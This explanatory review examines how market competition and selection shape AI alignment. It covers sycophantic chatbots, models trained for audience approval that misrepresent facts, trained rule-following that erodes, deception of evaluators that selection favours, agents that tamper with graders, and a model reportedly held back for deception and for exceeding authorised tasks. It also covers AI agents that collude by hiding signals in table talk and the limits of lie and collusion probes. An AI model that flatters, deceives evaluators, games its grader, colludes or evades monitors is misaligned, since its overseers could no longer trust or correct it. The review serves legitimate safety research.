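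Unlike the users in the trial, the wider public mocked the new version, whose replies included praise for the business potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, but went back only to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Some of the flattery remained because an older version would have lacked improvements in maths, science and coding that the company wanted to keep.

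GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competitive pressure was the greatest the company had ever faced. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. OpenAI's spokesperson defended return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. That can be true, but a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because people in distress may also use a chatbot more.

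This evidence comes from one company, so it can't show how often usage figures override other tests. Experiments give a better idea of what users want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of 500 people, participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

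*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants did not want more sycophancy than an ordinary model already provided, which would make sense if companies had already matched their users' taste. The two findings are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Competition would then push products towards the amount users like, which may still be bad for their decisions. A reward model may not be an independent check. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, like the people they learn from, sometimes score agreeable answers above correct ones.

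### Training for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when customers choosing what they would buy replace raters choosing the better answer. Two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

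For each source, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, commented on them and chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem, with the relative change from before training in brackets.

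| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
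| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

The trained models also became more persuasive. Each competed against its untrained version, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. Llama won about 56% of sales contests after either rejection fine-tuning or text feedback. Qwen's social media posts won 55% of contests after rejection fine-tuning and 58% after text feedback. In elections, the trained models won 52–55%.

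The relative increases can sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but that means about 15 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. Qwen also gained almost no sales, winning 50.1% of contests, so the false claims can't have increased its sales much. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The abstract makes the link between success and deception look tighter than it is, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback, a different training method.

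The check for disinformation was also narrow, since it covered only numbers and quantitative claims that were not in the source. It could catch a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, but not an invented quotation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters described by a few demographic traits, such as age and income, instead of a biography. Misrepresentation again rose by an average of 18%, and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

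El and Zou also tested whether the training would persuade real people, though only for Llama's sales pitches. Participants preferred the version trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but doesn't show that false claims made them so. Real customers can also look things up, and El and Zou suggest that penalties for invented claims might reduce the problem. The experiment supports only the conclusion that training for an audience's approval often makes small models less truthful, even when they are instructed to tell the truth.

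### Can trained restraint last?

Brennan and colleagues model what happens when a developer teaches its AI to follow a rule of conduct and the AI then meets an environment that rewards something else. In their model, each copy in a lineage chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule that forbids it. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, and it is the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action produce $m$ new copies each, and the others produce none.

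In their example, the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and the rule 20% of the time. If a share $f$ of the copies does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ when the task pays and $m(1-f)$ when the rule does. Its average logarithmic growth is

$$0.8\log(mf)+0.2\log\big(m(1-f)\big).$$

This is highest when $0.8/f=0.2/(1-f)$, which gives $f=0.8$, so the fastest-growing lineage splits its copies 80 to 20. With $m=2$, it grows by about 21% a generation in the long run. A lineage that splits 95 to 5 grows by only about 5%, and one whose copies all do the task dies out the first time the rule earns the reward, which takes five generations on average. But a single copy would do better by always doing the task, because it would earn a reward 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a copy in the 80-to-20 lineage.

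Like the insurance in Lo and Zhao's earlier model, the split protects a lineage against a shock that hits every copy, as a new law or a scandal might. If each copy faced its own customer, with no shared risk, the lineage would grow fastest by always doing the task. The 80 to 20 split reflects only what the environment rewards, and Brennan and colleagues stress that this may differ from what people ought to value.

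The model also allows the copies to learn. Take a rule that people always want the AI to obey, and suppose it has experienced this $n_H$ times. It then enters an environment that pays only for completing the task. If the AI had no initial leaning either way, its probability of breaking the rule after $n$ experiences there is

$$\frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}.$$

After 1,000 lessons in obeying the rule, the AI needs 1,000 opposite lessons before it breaks the rule half the time, but the first violation comes much sooner. If somebody checks one copy after each opposite lesson, a violation becomes more likely than not within 37 lessons. If 100 copies are running and somebody checks them all, it becomes more likely than not within four. Ten times as many lessons in obeying delay the first violation only about threefold, because the delay grows with the square root of their number, $n_H$.

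Restraint weakens further when an AI forgets its earlier training. If its estimates move a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, it will break the rule at least half the time after seven task-only experiences, however long that training lasted. Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks that learned to predict which action was rewarded. Networks that kept practising on their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only experiences in each situation, while those trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four.

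Selection alone can erode restraint as fast as learning can. Brennan and colleagues show that if a market contains many AI lineages with fixed habits, and those habits initially vary across lineages in a certain way, the average habit changes exactly as a single learner's behaviour would.

Real markets rarely pay for task completion alone, since customers and courts sometimes punish bad conduct. A real product also loses some business after a mistake rather than disappearing at once. Brennan and colleagues have not tested the model on language models, but they propose an experiment to do so. Their numbers are therefore not forecasts. The distinction between reversing a habit and seeing its first lapse is still useful for anyone who tests an AI after further training, because an AI that nearly always obeys a rule may already be breaking it somewhere among millions of copies.

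### What the developer still controls

Reward modelling still lets a developer teach standards that are too subtle to write down, and every copy of the model starts out with them. The developer can ask raters to consider people outside the transaction, so that a sales AI loses points for a pitch that would please its client but endanger bystanders. These standards last only if later competition doesn't override them, so relying on them means assuming that the designer sets the AI's objective.

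A developer can largely make that assumption true for its own products. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception even when trials with users look good. A developer can also completely prohibit an action it is sure is never acceptable. In Brennan and colleagues' model, such a prohibition never weakens, but an AI with a mistaken prohibition can't learn that it is mistaken. In the example of the five candidates, training that removed 0.35 standard deviations of flattery before each release would cancel the effect of choosing the most popular version. The company would have to measure flattery to do this, and accept losing any users who came back for it.

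But no developer can make the assumption true for its rivals. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model, the company's training service rejected their election data but accepted their sales and social media data. Nobody could refuse them the open-weight Qwen and Llama models, and each training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

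## Can oversight hold when the overseers compete?

A reward model records what raters approved of before an AI system went on sale. Once the system is in use, somebody also has to check what it does and be able to act on what they find. The simplest oversight is human review, in which a person reads each action the AI proposes and approves or rejects it. This fails when the AI produces more than people can read, or work they can't judge.

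Researchers have proposed two main ways to extend human judgement. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei put forward in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so honest arguments win even if the judge knows less than the debaters. In AI-assisted evaluation, other AI systems test a model, grade its answers or flag suspicious actions, and people examine only a sample or the hardest cases.

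Debate has had some success. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models, compared with 60% without help. The models could quote the stories, and the people could see which quotations were genuine.

Without such a check, questioning by a rival seems to achieve little. In one version of the bidding contests run by Ying and colleagues, agents could challenge each other's claims over several rounds before the client chose a winner, but the client had no way to find out who was right. Agents made at least one false claim in 80–92% of these sessions, compared with 84–94% when each submitted a single bid. Longer conversations give agents more chances to lie, so questioning may have helped more than these figures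 suggest.

Human review, debate and AI-assisted evaluation all need a judge with enough time, the authority to stop the AI, and a reason to use that authority. Researchers supply all of these in a laboratory, but in a company the judge's employer has to provide them at its own expense and may lose customers by doing so.

### What it costs to keep reviewing

Suppose two firms use AI to screen tenants for landlords. Each sells 100,000 reports a month at $5 each, and a report costs $2 to produce before human review. A reviewer paid $30 an hour can check 20 reports an hour, so review adds $1.50 per report. If one firm stops reviewing, its reports arrive at once instead of the next day, and 40% of the other firm's customers switch to it.

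| Firm A's monthly profit | Firm B reviews | Firm B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A reviews** | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| **Firm A skips review** | $420,000 | $300,000 |

If B skips review, continuing to review costs A $210,000 a month, made up of $90,000 in pay for reviewers and $120,000 it could have earned from the customers who left. Both firms also do better when neither reviews than when both do, so they have no reason to agree to keep reviewing.

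The benefits of review go to the applicants. Suppose one unreviewed report in 1,000 wrongly describes an applicant as a bad tenant, which costs that person $4,000, and reviewers catch three-quarters of these errors. Review then prevents $3 of harm per report and costs $1.50. If the law made A pay a share $\ell$ of the harm, and A kept its customers either way, A would review once $\ell$ reached 50%. If reviewing instead meant losing customers to a rival that skips it, A would compare a profit of $60{,}000(1.5-\ell)$ with review to $100{,}000(3-4\ell)$ without, and would review only if $\ell$ were at least about 62%.

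*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that when nobody pays for unverified failures, firms cut their spending on verification to the lowest feasible level. Legal liability, insurance requirements and damage to a firm's reputation raise $\ell$. Firms also have a stronger incentive to verify larger deployments, because they have more to lose. However, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that more spending on verification does not necessarily make people better off.

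AI-assisted evaluation could reduce the cost of human review. If software checked every report and people read only the 5% it flagged as doubtful, human review would cost about 8 cents per report instead of $1.50, and most reports would go out without delay. Even firms with little liability might then keep human review. The quality of oversight would depend on how well the software flags the reports that people need to read.

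### Tests decide what survives

If developers build new AI systems from those that pass a test, the test influences what later systems are like as well as measuring current ones. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 80 are safe, 15 are plainly unsafe, and five are unsafe but very good at passing tests. If 90% of the safe candidates pass, along with 10% of the plainly unsafe ones and all five that are good at passing tests, the unsafe share falls from 20% of the candidates to about 8% of those that pass.

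Now suppose that developers base the next candidates on those that passed, in the same proportions, and repeat the test. The unsafe share is back up to 15% after ten rounds and 34% after twenty. Nearly all the plainly unsafe systems disappear early on, but the good test-takers make up a larger share every round because the test wrongly rejects a tenth of the safe systems. A test that never rejected safe systems would stop this growth but would not remove the good test-takers.

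Harris proves a more general result for AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Biological mutations are small and mostly reversible, but an AI might design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore represents possible designs as an infinite branching tree in which no design occurs twice. Fitness may not rise in this model, because a successful system may design poor successors. To rule this out, Harris assumes that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable design.

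Harris then splits fitness into a part $f_C$ that comes from real capability and a part $f_D$ that comes from deceiving the people who allocate resources:

$$f=f_C+f_D.$$

If the most capable design has a fitness of 10 and the most effective deception adds 1, the highest possible fitness is 11, and only a system with both can reach it. Selection therefore maximises both capability and deception, and the size of the reward for deception affects only how long this takes.

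The proof does not show that deception is advantageous. If evaluators caught most lies and withdrew resources from the liars, honesty would have the highest $f_D$ and selection would favor it instead. Harris also assumes that deceptive systems are as good as honest ones at designing capable successors, and leaves out any response by evaluators or other AI systems. The result therefore applies best to deception that evaluators fail to detect for many generations. Even a population close to maximum fitness may be unsafe, because one rare, badly designed system could cause a catastrophe.

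### Deception without a deceiver

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which no model tries to deceive anyone. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two scores, one for how good it looks on an alignment test and one for how much good it does. A deceptive belief is one that looks good on the test but does harm. Models that do well on the test leave more descendants.

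In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between how good beliefs look and how good they are. This gives 25% if the test carries no information ($\rho=0$) and about 10% if $\rho=0.8$. With an uninformative test, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%, because it kept beliefs that looked good and many of those did harm. With a perfect test the share was zero. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the population settle sooner but hardly changed where it ended up.

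A later version drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a threefold increase. Beliefs from the neutral cluster did only slightly more good than harm on average, so some of them probably also looked good while doing harm. Deceptive beliefs therefore probably made up more than 10% from the start.

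Eicher also compared several remedies. When evaluators gradually became better at telling real value from appearance, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced average true value when done alone. Combining both changes with random mutation worked best. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points and true value rose, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are necessary.

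Eicher calls the loss of test scores economically destructive, but the scores in the simulation are not revenue, and a harder test lowers a model's score without making the model worse at its work. A stricter test hurts a developer only if customers or investors compare its scores with those from easier tests, or if the test delays a release. Neither Harris nor Eicher models this, because each uses one set of evaluators for the whole population, while real developers choose many of their own tests.

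Harris tentatively proposes allocating resources by performance on well-defined computing tasks instead of by human judgement, so that an AI would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market gives the idea some support, since fining agents for wrong sums, which software can check, produced very accurate agents. But Harris accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the tasks, and agents in the OpenAI evaluation that Lo and Zhao describe tried to fool or tamper with their grader. Many things people want from AI also can't be tested automatically, and rewarding only the testable ones can crowd out the rest.

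Objective criteria are especially hard to apply in a market. Revenue can be measured exactly without an evaluator's judgment, but it depends on the decisions of customers, who can be deceived. A developer can use Harris's remedy to choose among its own candidate models, but not to decide which products people buy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

If careful checks make an AI slower and more expensive, competition should weaken those checks. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, argues that safer agents will lose to reckless ones unless buyers can see the difference and will pay for it. AI developers have published safety commitments since 2023, so there is now some record to test this claim against.

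Several of these commitments depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

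Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made less sense while competitors were racing ahead. His explanation is fairly direct evidence that competition weakens such promises, since it comes from the company itself.

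These clauses have a sensible rationale, since a developer's own safeguard prevents little harm if a rival is going to cause that harm anyway. They could also help keep standards up, because a developer has less to gain by dropping a safeguard first if it knows others will respond. But that works only if developers can see what their rivals do, and they can't easily see how a rival tests or uses a model internally. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can also end up setting the standard for everybody.

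Companies have still taken costly precautions that no rival forced on them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had established that the model needed them, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

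OpenAI had acted differently in April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its staff's concerns. The later decision is the best single piece of evidence that safety tests can override commercial pressure. It also fits the view that competition protects people when customers bear the harm, because a business doesn't want an agent that lies to it or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have held back a model whose faults hurt only people who weren't its customers.

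A common deadline can reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting oversight alone. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). No signatory loses ground to another by complying, but the commitments are voluntary and don't cover the Chinese developers that produce the best open-weight models. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due at the end of January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

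An auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

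The record therefore supports only part of the claim about competition. Developers' written promises now depend more on what rivals do, but developers still sometimes hold back a product on their own. There are too few cases to say which tendency is stronger, and announced delays are much easier to count than quietly shortened tests.

### Overseeing the market

Even perfect tests of each model on its own would miss harm that arises when several of them trade. One response is to oversee the market itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents deal with one another. Its most important feature is permeability, meaning how easily events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it, might stop a crash from spreading to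 the ordinary economy. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to do things for people outside it.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that if nobody intervenes, agents will trade in the existing economy. The permeability of the boundary between agent markets and that economy depends on what everyone does, so no company can control it alone. A firm that confines its own agents gives up business and still suffers if its rivals' agents cause a crash.

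Agents can make thousands of decisions in the time a person takes to read one, so *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes oversight in three tiers. AI overseers watch every transaction, automated adjudicators freeze suspicious accounts and gather evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. Suppose agents make ten million transactions a day. If the overseers flag one in 1,000 and the adjudicators settle 99% of those, the experts examine a manageable 100 cases a day. However, the experts never see problems the AI overseers miss.

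*Distributional AGI Safety* responds to such gaps by layering market rules, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and law. Four layers that each miss 10% of problems would together miss only one in 10,000, provided they fail independently. If all four shared a blind spot for 5% of problems, they would together miss at least one in 20. Overseers built on the same few models as the traders could well share the traders' blind spots, since Kim and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes.

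The proposals contain several specific tools.

**Trading halts.** An automatic circuit breaker can slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous, as a five-second pause did in the 2010 flash crash. Tomašev and colleagues want graduated responses, from charging very fast agents more to pausing the whole market. But a halt can also make things worse. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after traders had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the exact triggers secret, mainly because agents would learn to stay just below a known limit. Secrecy might also reduce such rushes, but it would make the overseers' decisions harder to challenge.

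**Identity and bonds.** Each agent would have a digital identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legally responsible owner. This would make it harder for one dishonest seller to keep reappearing under new names, as in the simulated used-car market. Agents could also have to deposit a bond before taking on risky work. If cheating brings in $G$, which the agent keeps only if nobody catches it, and the chance of being caught is $d$, the bond $B$ deters cheating if

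$$B>\frac{1-d}{d}\,G.$$

To deter an agent that could gain $1,000 with a 20% chance of being caught, a bond would have to exceed $4,000. Doubling the chance of being caught to 40% reduces the minimum to $1,500. Better detection therefore also helps small honest sellers, who might not be able to afford a large bond.

Market operators could charge agents for the harm they cause others. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, agents share a database, and an agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for the rest. Agents would pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add new, verifiable information. The right fee is easy to calculate for duplicates but much harder to calculate for a misleading sales pitch.

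**Liability and insurance.** When many agents contribute to a loss, courts may be unable to tell which one caused it. Both proposals suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm responsible without identifying the employee at fault. Insurers could then charge more for dangerous agents or refuse to cover them. This approach is easiest to apply when the agents belong to one business. If agents from competing firms drift into charging high prices, there is no common owner to sue.

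### Rules that reward the right behaviour

Changing what a market rewards may reduce the need for policing. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that adaptive agents learn to do whatever the rules make profitable, so aligning the agents may not be enough if the rules reward harmful behaviour. It cites a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder, which found that even extremely simple trading programs produced important features of a working market, largely because of the market's rules.

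Their main example is speed. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose public news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.10 while an old offer to sell at $10.00 is still open. The first buyer to react gains 10 cents, and one who is a microsecond slower gets nothing. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that such races accounted for about a fifth of trading in leading London shares.

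A frequent batch auction collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Buyers who have seen the news then have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.10 and makes a microsecond's lead worth almost nothing. A similar rule might have helped in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, where customers' agents usually took the first offer. If the marketplace had held all offers for a minute and shown them together, businesses would have gained nothing by replying first.

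Such rules have limits. Batch auctions make price updates less continuous, and they do not stop sellers from learning to keep prices high. Inverso and colleagues, who report no experiments of their own, point out that designers can build some properties into a market, such as always giving priority to the better offer, while others depend on how the agents respond. Rules can also conflict. Overseers need a full record of transactions, but Bichler and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high when they could read the full history of their rivals' prices, so the record should not be open to every trader.

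| Measure | Who would enforce it | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled agent economy | The marketplace's operator, under a regulator | Tomašev and colleagues call for pilot schemes and report none |
| Trading halts | Exchanges and marketplaces | Stock and futures exchanges have used them, with mixed results |
| Identity and bonds | Marketplaces, backed by law | Simulations show the harm from fake sellers, but did not test these remedies |
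| Fees for harm to others | Marketplaces or tax authorities | Tomašev and colleagues give examples but no trial |
| Liability and insurance | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Long in use for companies, but unsettled for groups of AI agents |
| Batch auctions | Exchanges and marketplaces | Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches until 2020 |

Marketplaces and exchanges would do much of the enforcing, and they also compete for business. A marketplace that charges fees, demands bonds and pauses trading may lose agents to one that doesn't. Buyers might prefer the stricter marketplace if it protects them from fraud, but they have little reason to prefer it for protecting outsiders. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also call for international rules, so that dangerous agents can't move to a country with weaker rules.

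Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government licenses private overseers that compete to certify companies. Competition could make these overseers cheaper and more inventive than a government agency. It could also make them lenient if companies can choose among them, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Assigning overseers at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce that risk, but it would also remove much of the competition meant to improve them.

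## Can inspecting one model reveal a failure that arises between models?

Market rules act on what AI agents do once they are trading. An overseer might prefer to find problems earlier by examining the models with interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. This has an advantage over questioning a model, which can give a false answer even when its internal computations still represent true and false statements differently.

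### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods for interpreting them. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. A linear probe gives activations $h$ the score $w\cdot h$, and training chooses the weights $w$ so that, for example, lies score higher than honest statements.

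Other methods try to explain the computation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers split activations into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable. They then trace circuits, the connections through which features produce a result. Anthropic has trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. To test whether a feature causes a behaviour, researchers change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

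Probes have recently become good at catching lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Even at that error rate, most of the denials the probe flags will be honest if lies are rare. If 100 out of a million denials are lies, the probe finds 94 of them and also flags about 30,000 honest ones. Lowering the rate of false alarms can make a probe miss many more lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a random dishonest case scored above a random honest one 97.9% of the time. It caught 57% of dishonest cases when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19%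 when it could flag at most 1%.

Most safety work that inspects a single model looks for a bad goal or deception inside it. Anthropic, for example, trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. A market may cause harm even if no model in it has such an objective.

### Shared plans, local rules and selected habits

Sometimes the harmful plan is present in each agent involved, so inspecting one could reveal it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a blackjack game among four AI agents, two of which had privately agreed on a code. One counted the cards and hid the count in its table talk, and the other used the count to decide how much to bet. A perfect reading of either cheating agent's internals would reveal both the code and its purpose.

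Suppose two sellers each charge what their rival charged last time. If both start at the same price, they stay there, whether it is $1.90 (roughly the monopoly price in the pricing simulations described earlier) or $1.47 (roughly the competitive price). A perfect reading of both sellers would find the same rule in either case and no plan to overcharge anyone. Against a rival that always undercuts by a cent, a seller using this rule would follow prices down, which is why customers like shops that promise to match prices. The harm depends on two facts about the market, the combination of sellers' rules and the starting price.

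A language model can explain its pricing accurately and still earn collusive profits. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices for 300 rounds and compared the causes each model cited in its reasoning with those that statistical tests found in its behaviour. With two sellers, GPT-5's explanations fitted its behaviour best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, yet it earned 56% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 98%. Its explanations fitted less well, but it openly expressed cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, so reading its reasoning could have alerted a regulator. Lee and Park studied written reasoning, not activations, and every seller in a market used the same model. They conclude that regulators still need to check prices.

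Selection can produce a harmful pattern without any agent having a rule about it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, a charge for text made inaccurate agents spread, although nobody had told the agents about the charge. Inspecting the final agents perfectly would show that they got sums wrong because they skipped the intermediate steps, but not why such agents had become common. All the agents ran on the same model, and its weights were identical in the first and last rounds.

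The missing information is in the records of which agents went bankrupt and which were copied. In terms of the Price equation, interpretability might measure a trait $z$ that is hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to deceive. Calculating the covariance of $z$ with fitness $f$ also requires sales or usage figures. A developer could combine these measurements by checking whether each generation's bestselling models score unusually high on a probe for deception.

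### Probing a whole group

Shared plans are the most promising target for probes, and Rose and colleagues tested several ways to combine different agents' probe scores. They trained their probes on committees in which two of four members secretly steered a vote. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3, 2.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 2.6, which suggests that two members differ from the rest.

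The probes transferred well to blackjack. For each of four open-weight models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples of collusion, caught only 11 of 20 cases. Results were much worse on new tasks such as sabotaging code reviews and manipulating share prices, where the best method caught 38% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The near-perfect scores may also be misleading, because every colluder in the training data had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish the refusers from the colluders. Their own best probe could, with an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from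 the text the model was processing, because the probe had mostly learned to detect the instruction.

Inspecting one model can still be useful if an attacker has slipped a secret instruction to an agent. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the intended outcome in public before the vote, so anyone reading only the discussion would have seen little evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without any instruction, and their probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

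Detecting an agent's own decision to join the scheme was harder. Mohsin and Rahman let agents choose freely and trained another probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and adding more examples of agents that joined didn't help.

They also tested whether the pattern their main probe found affects behaviour. When they erased it from the colluders' activations, collusion's success rate fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern did not reduce it. Adding the probe's pattern to the refusers' activations did not make them collude. The pattern therefore contributes to collusion but isn't enough to cause it alone.

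Collusion in markets may more often arise without instruction, and the evidence that probes can detect this kind is weaker. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a fault stops them from seeing enough of it to judge. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. A model that checked the agents' written justifications found coordination expressed in only two of the 229 cases. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, in which case there was no plan to detect.

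### Measuring coordination from outside

Another approach ignores the models' internals and looks for statistical signs that a group acts as a unit. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses information theory, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X_{k,t}$ be what agent $k$ does in round $t$, and $V_t$ the state of the whole group. One of Riedl's measures is

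$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity gives about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the agents do when considered separately and added up.

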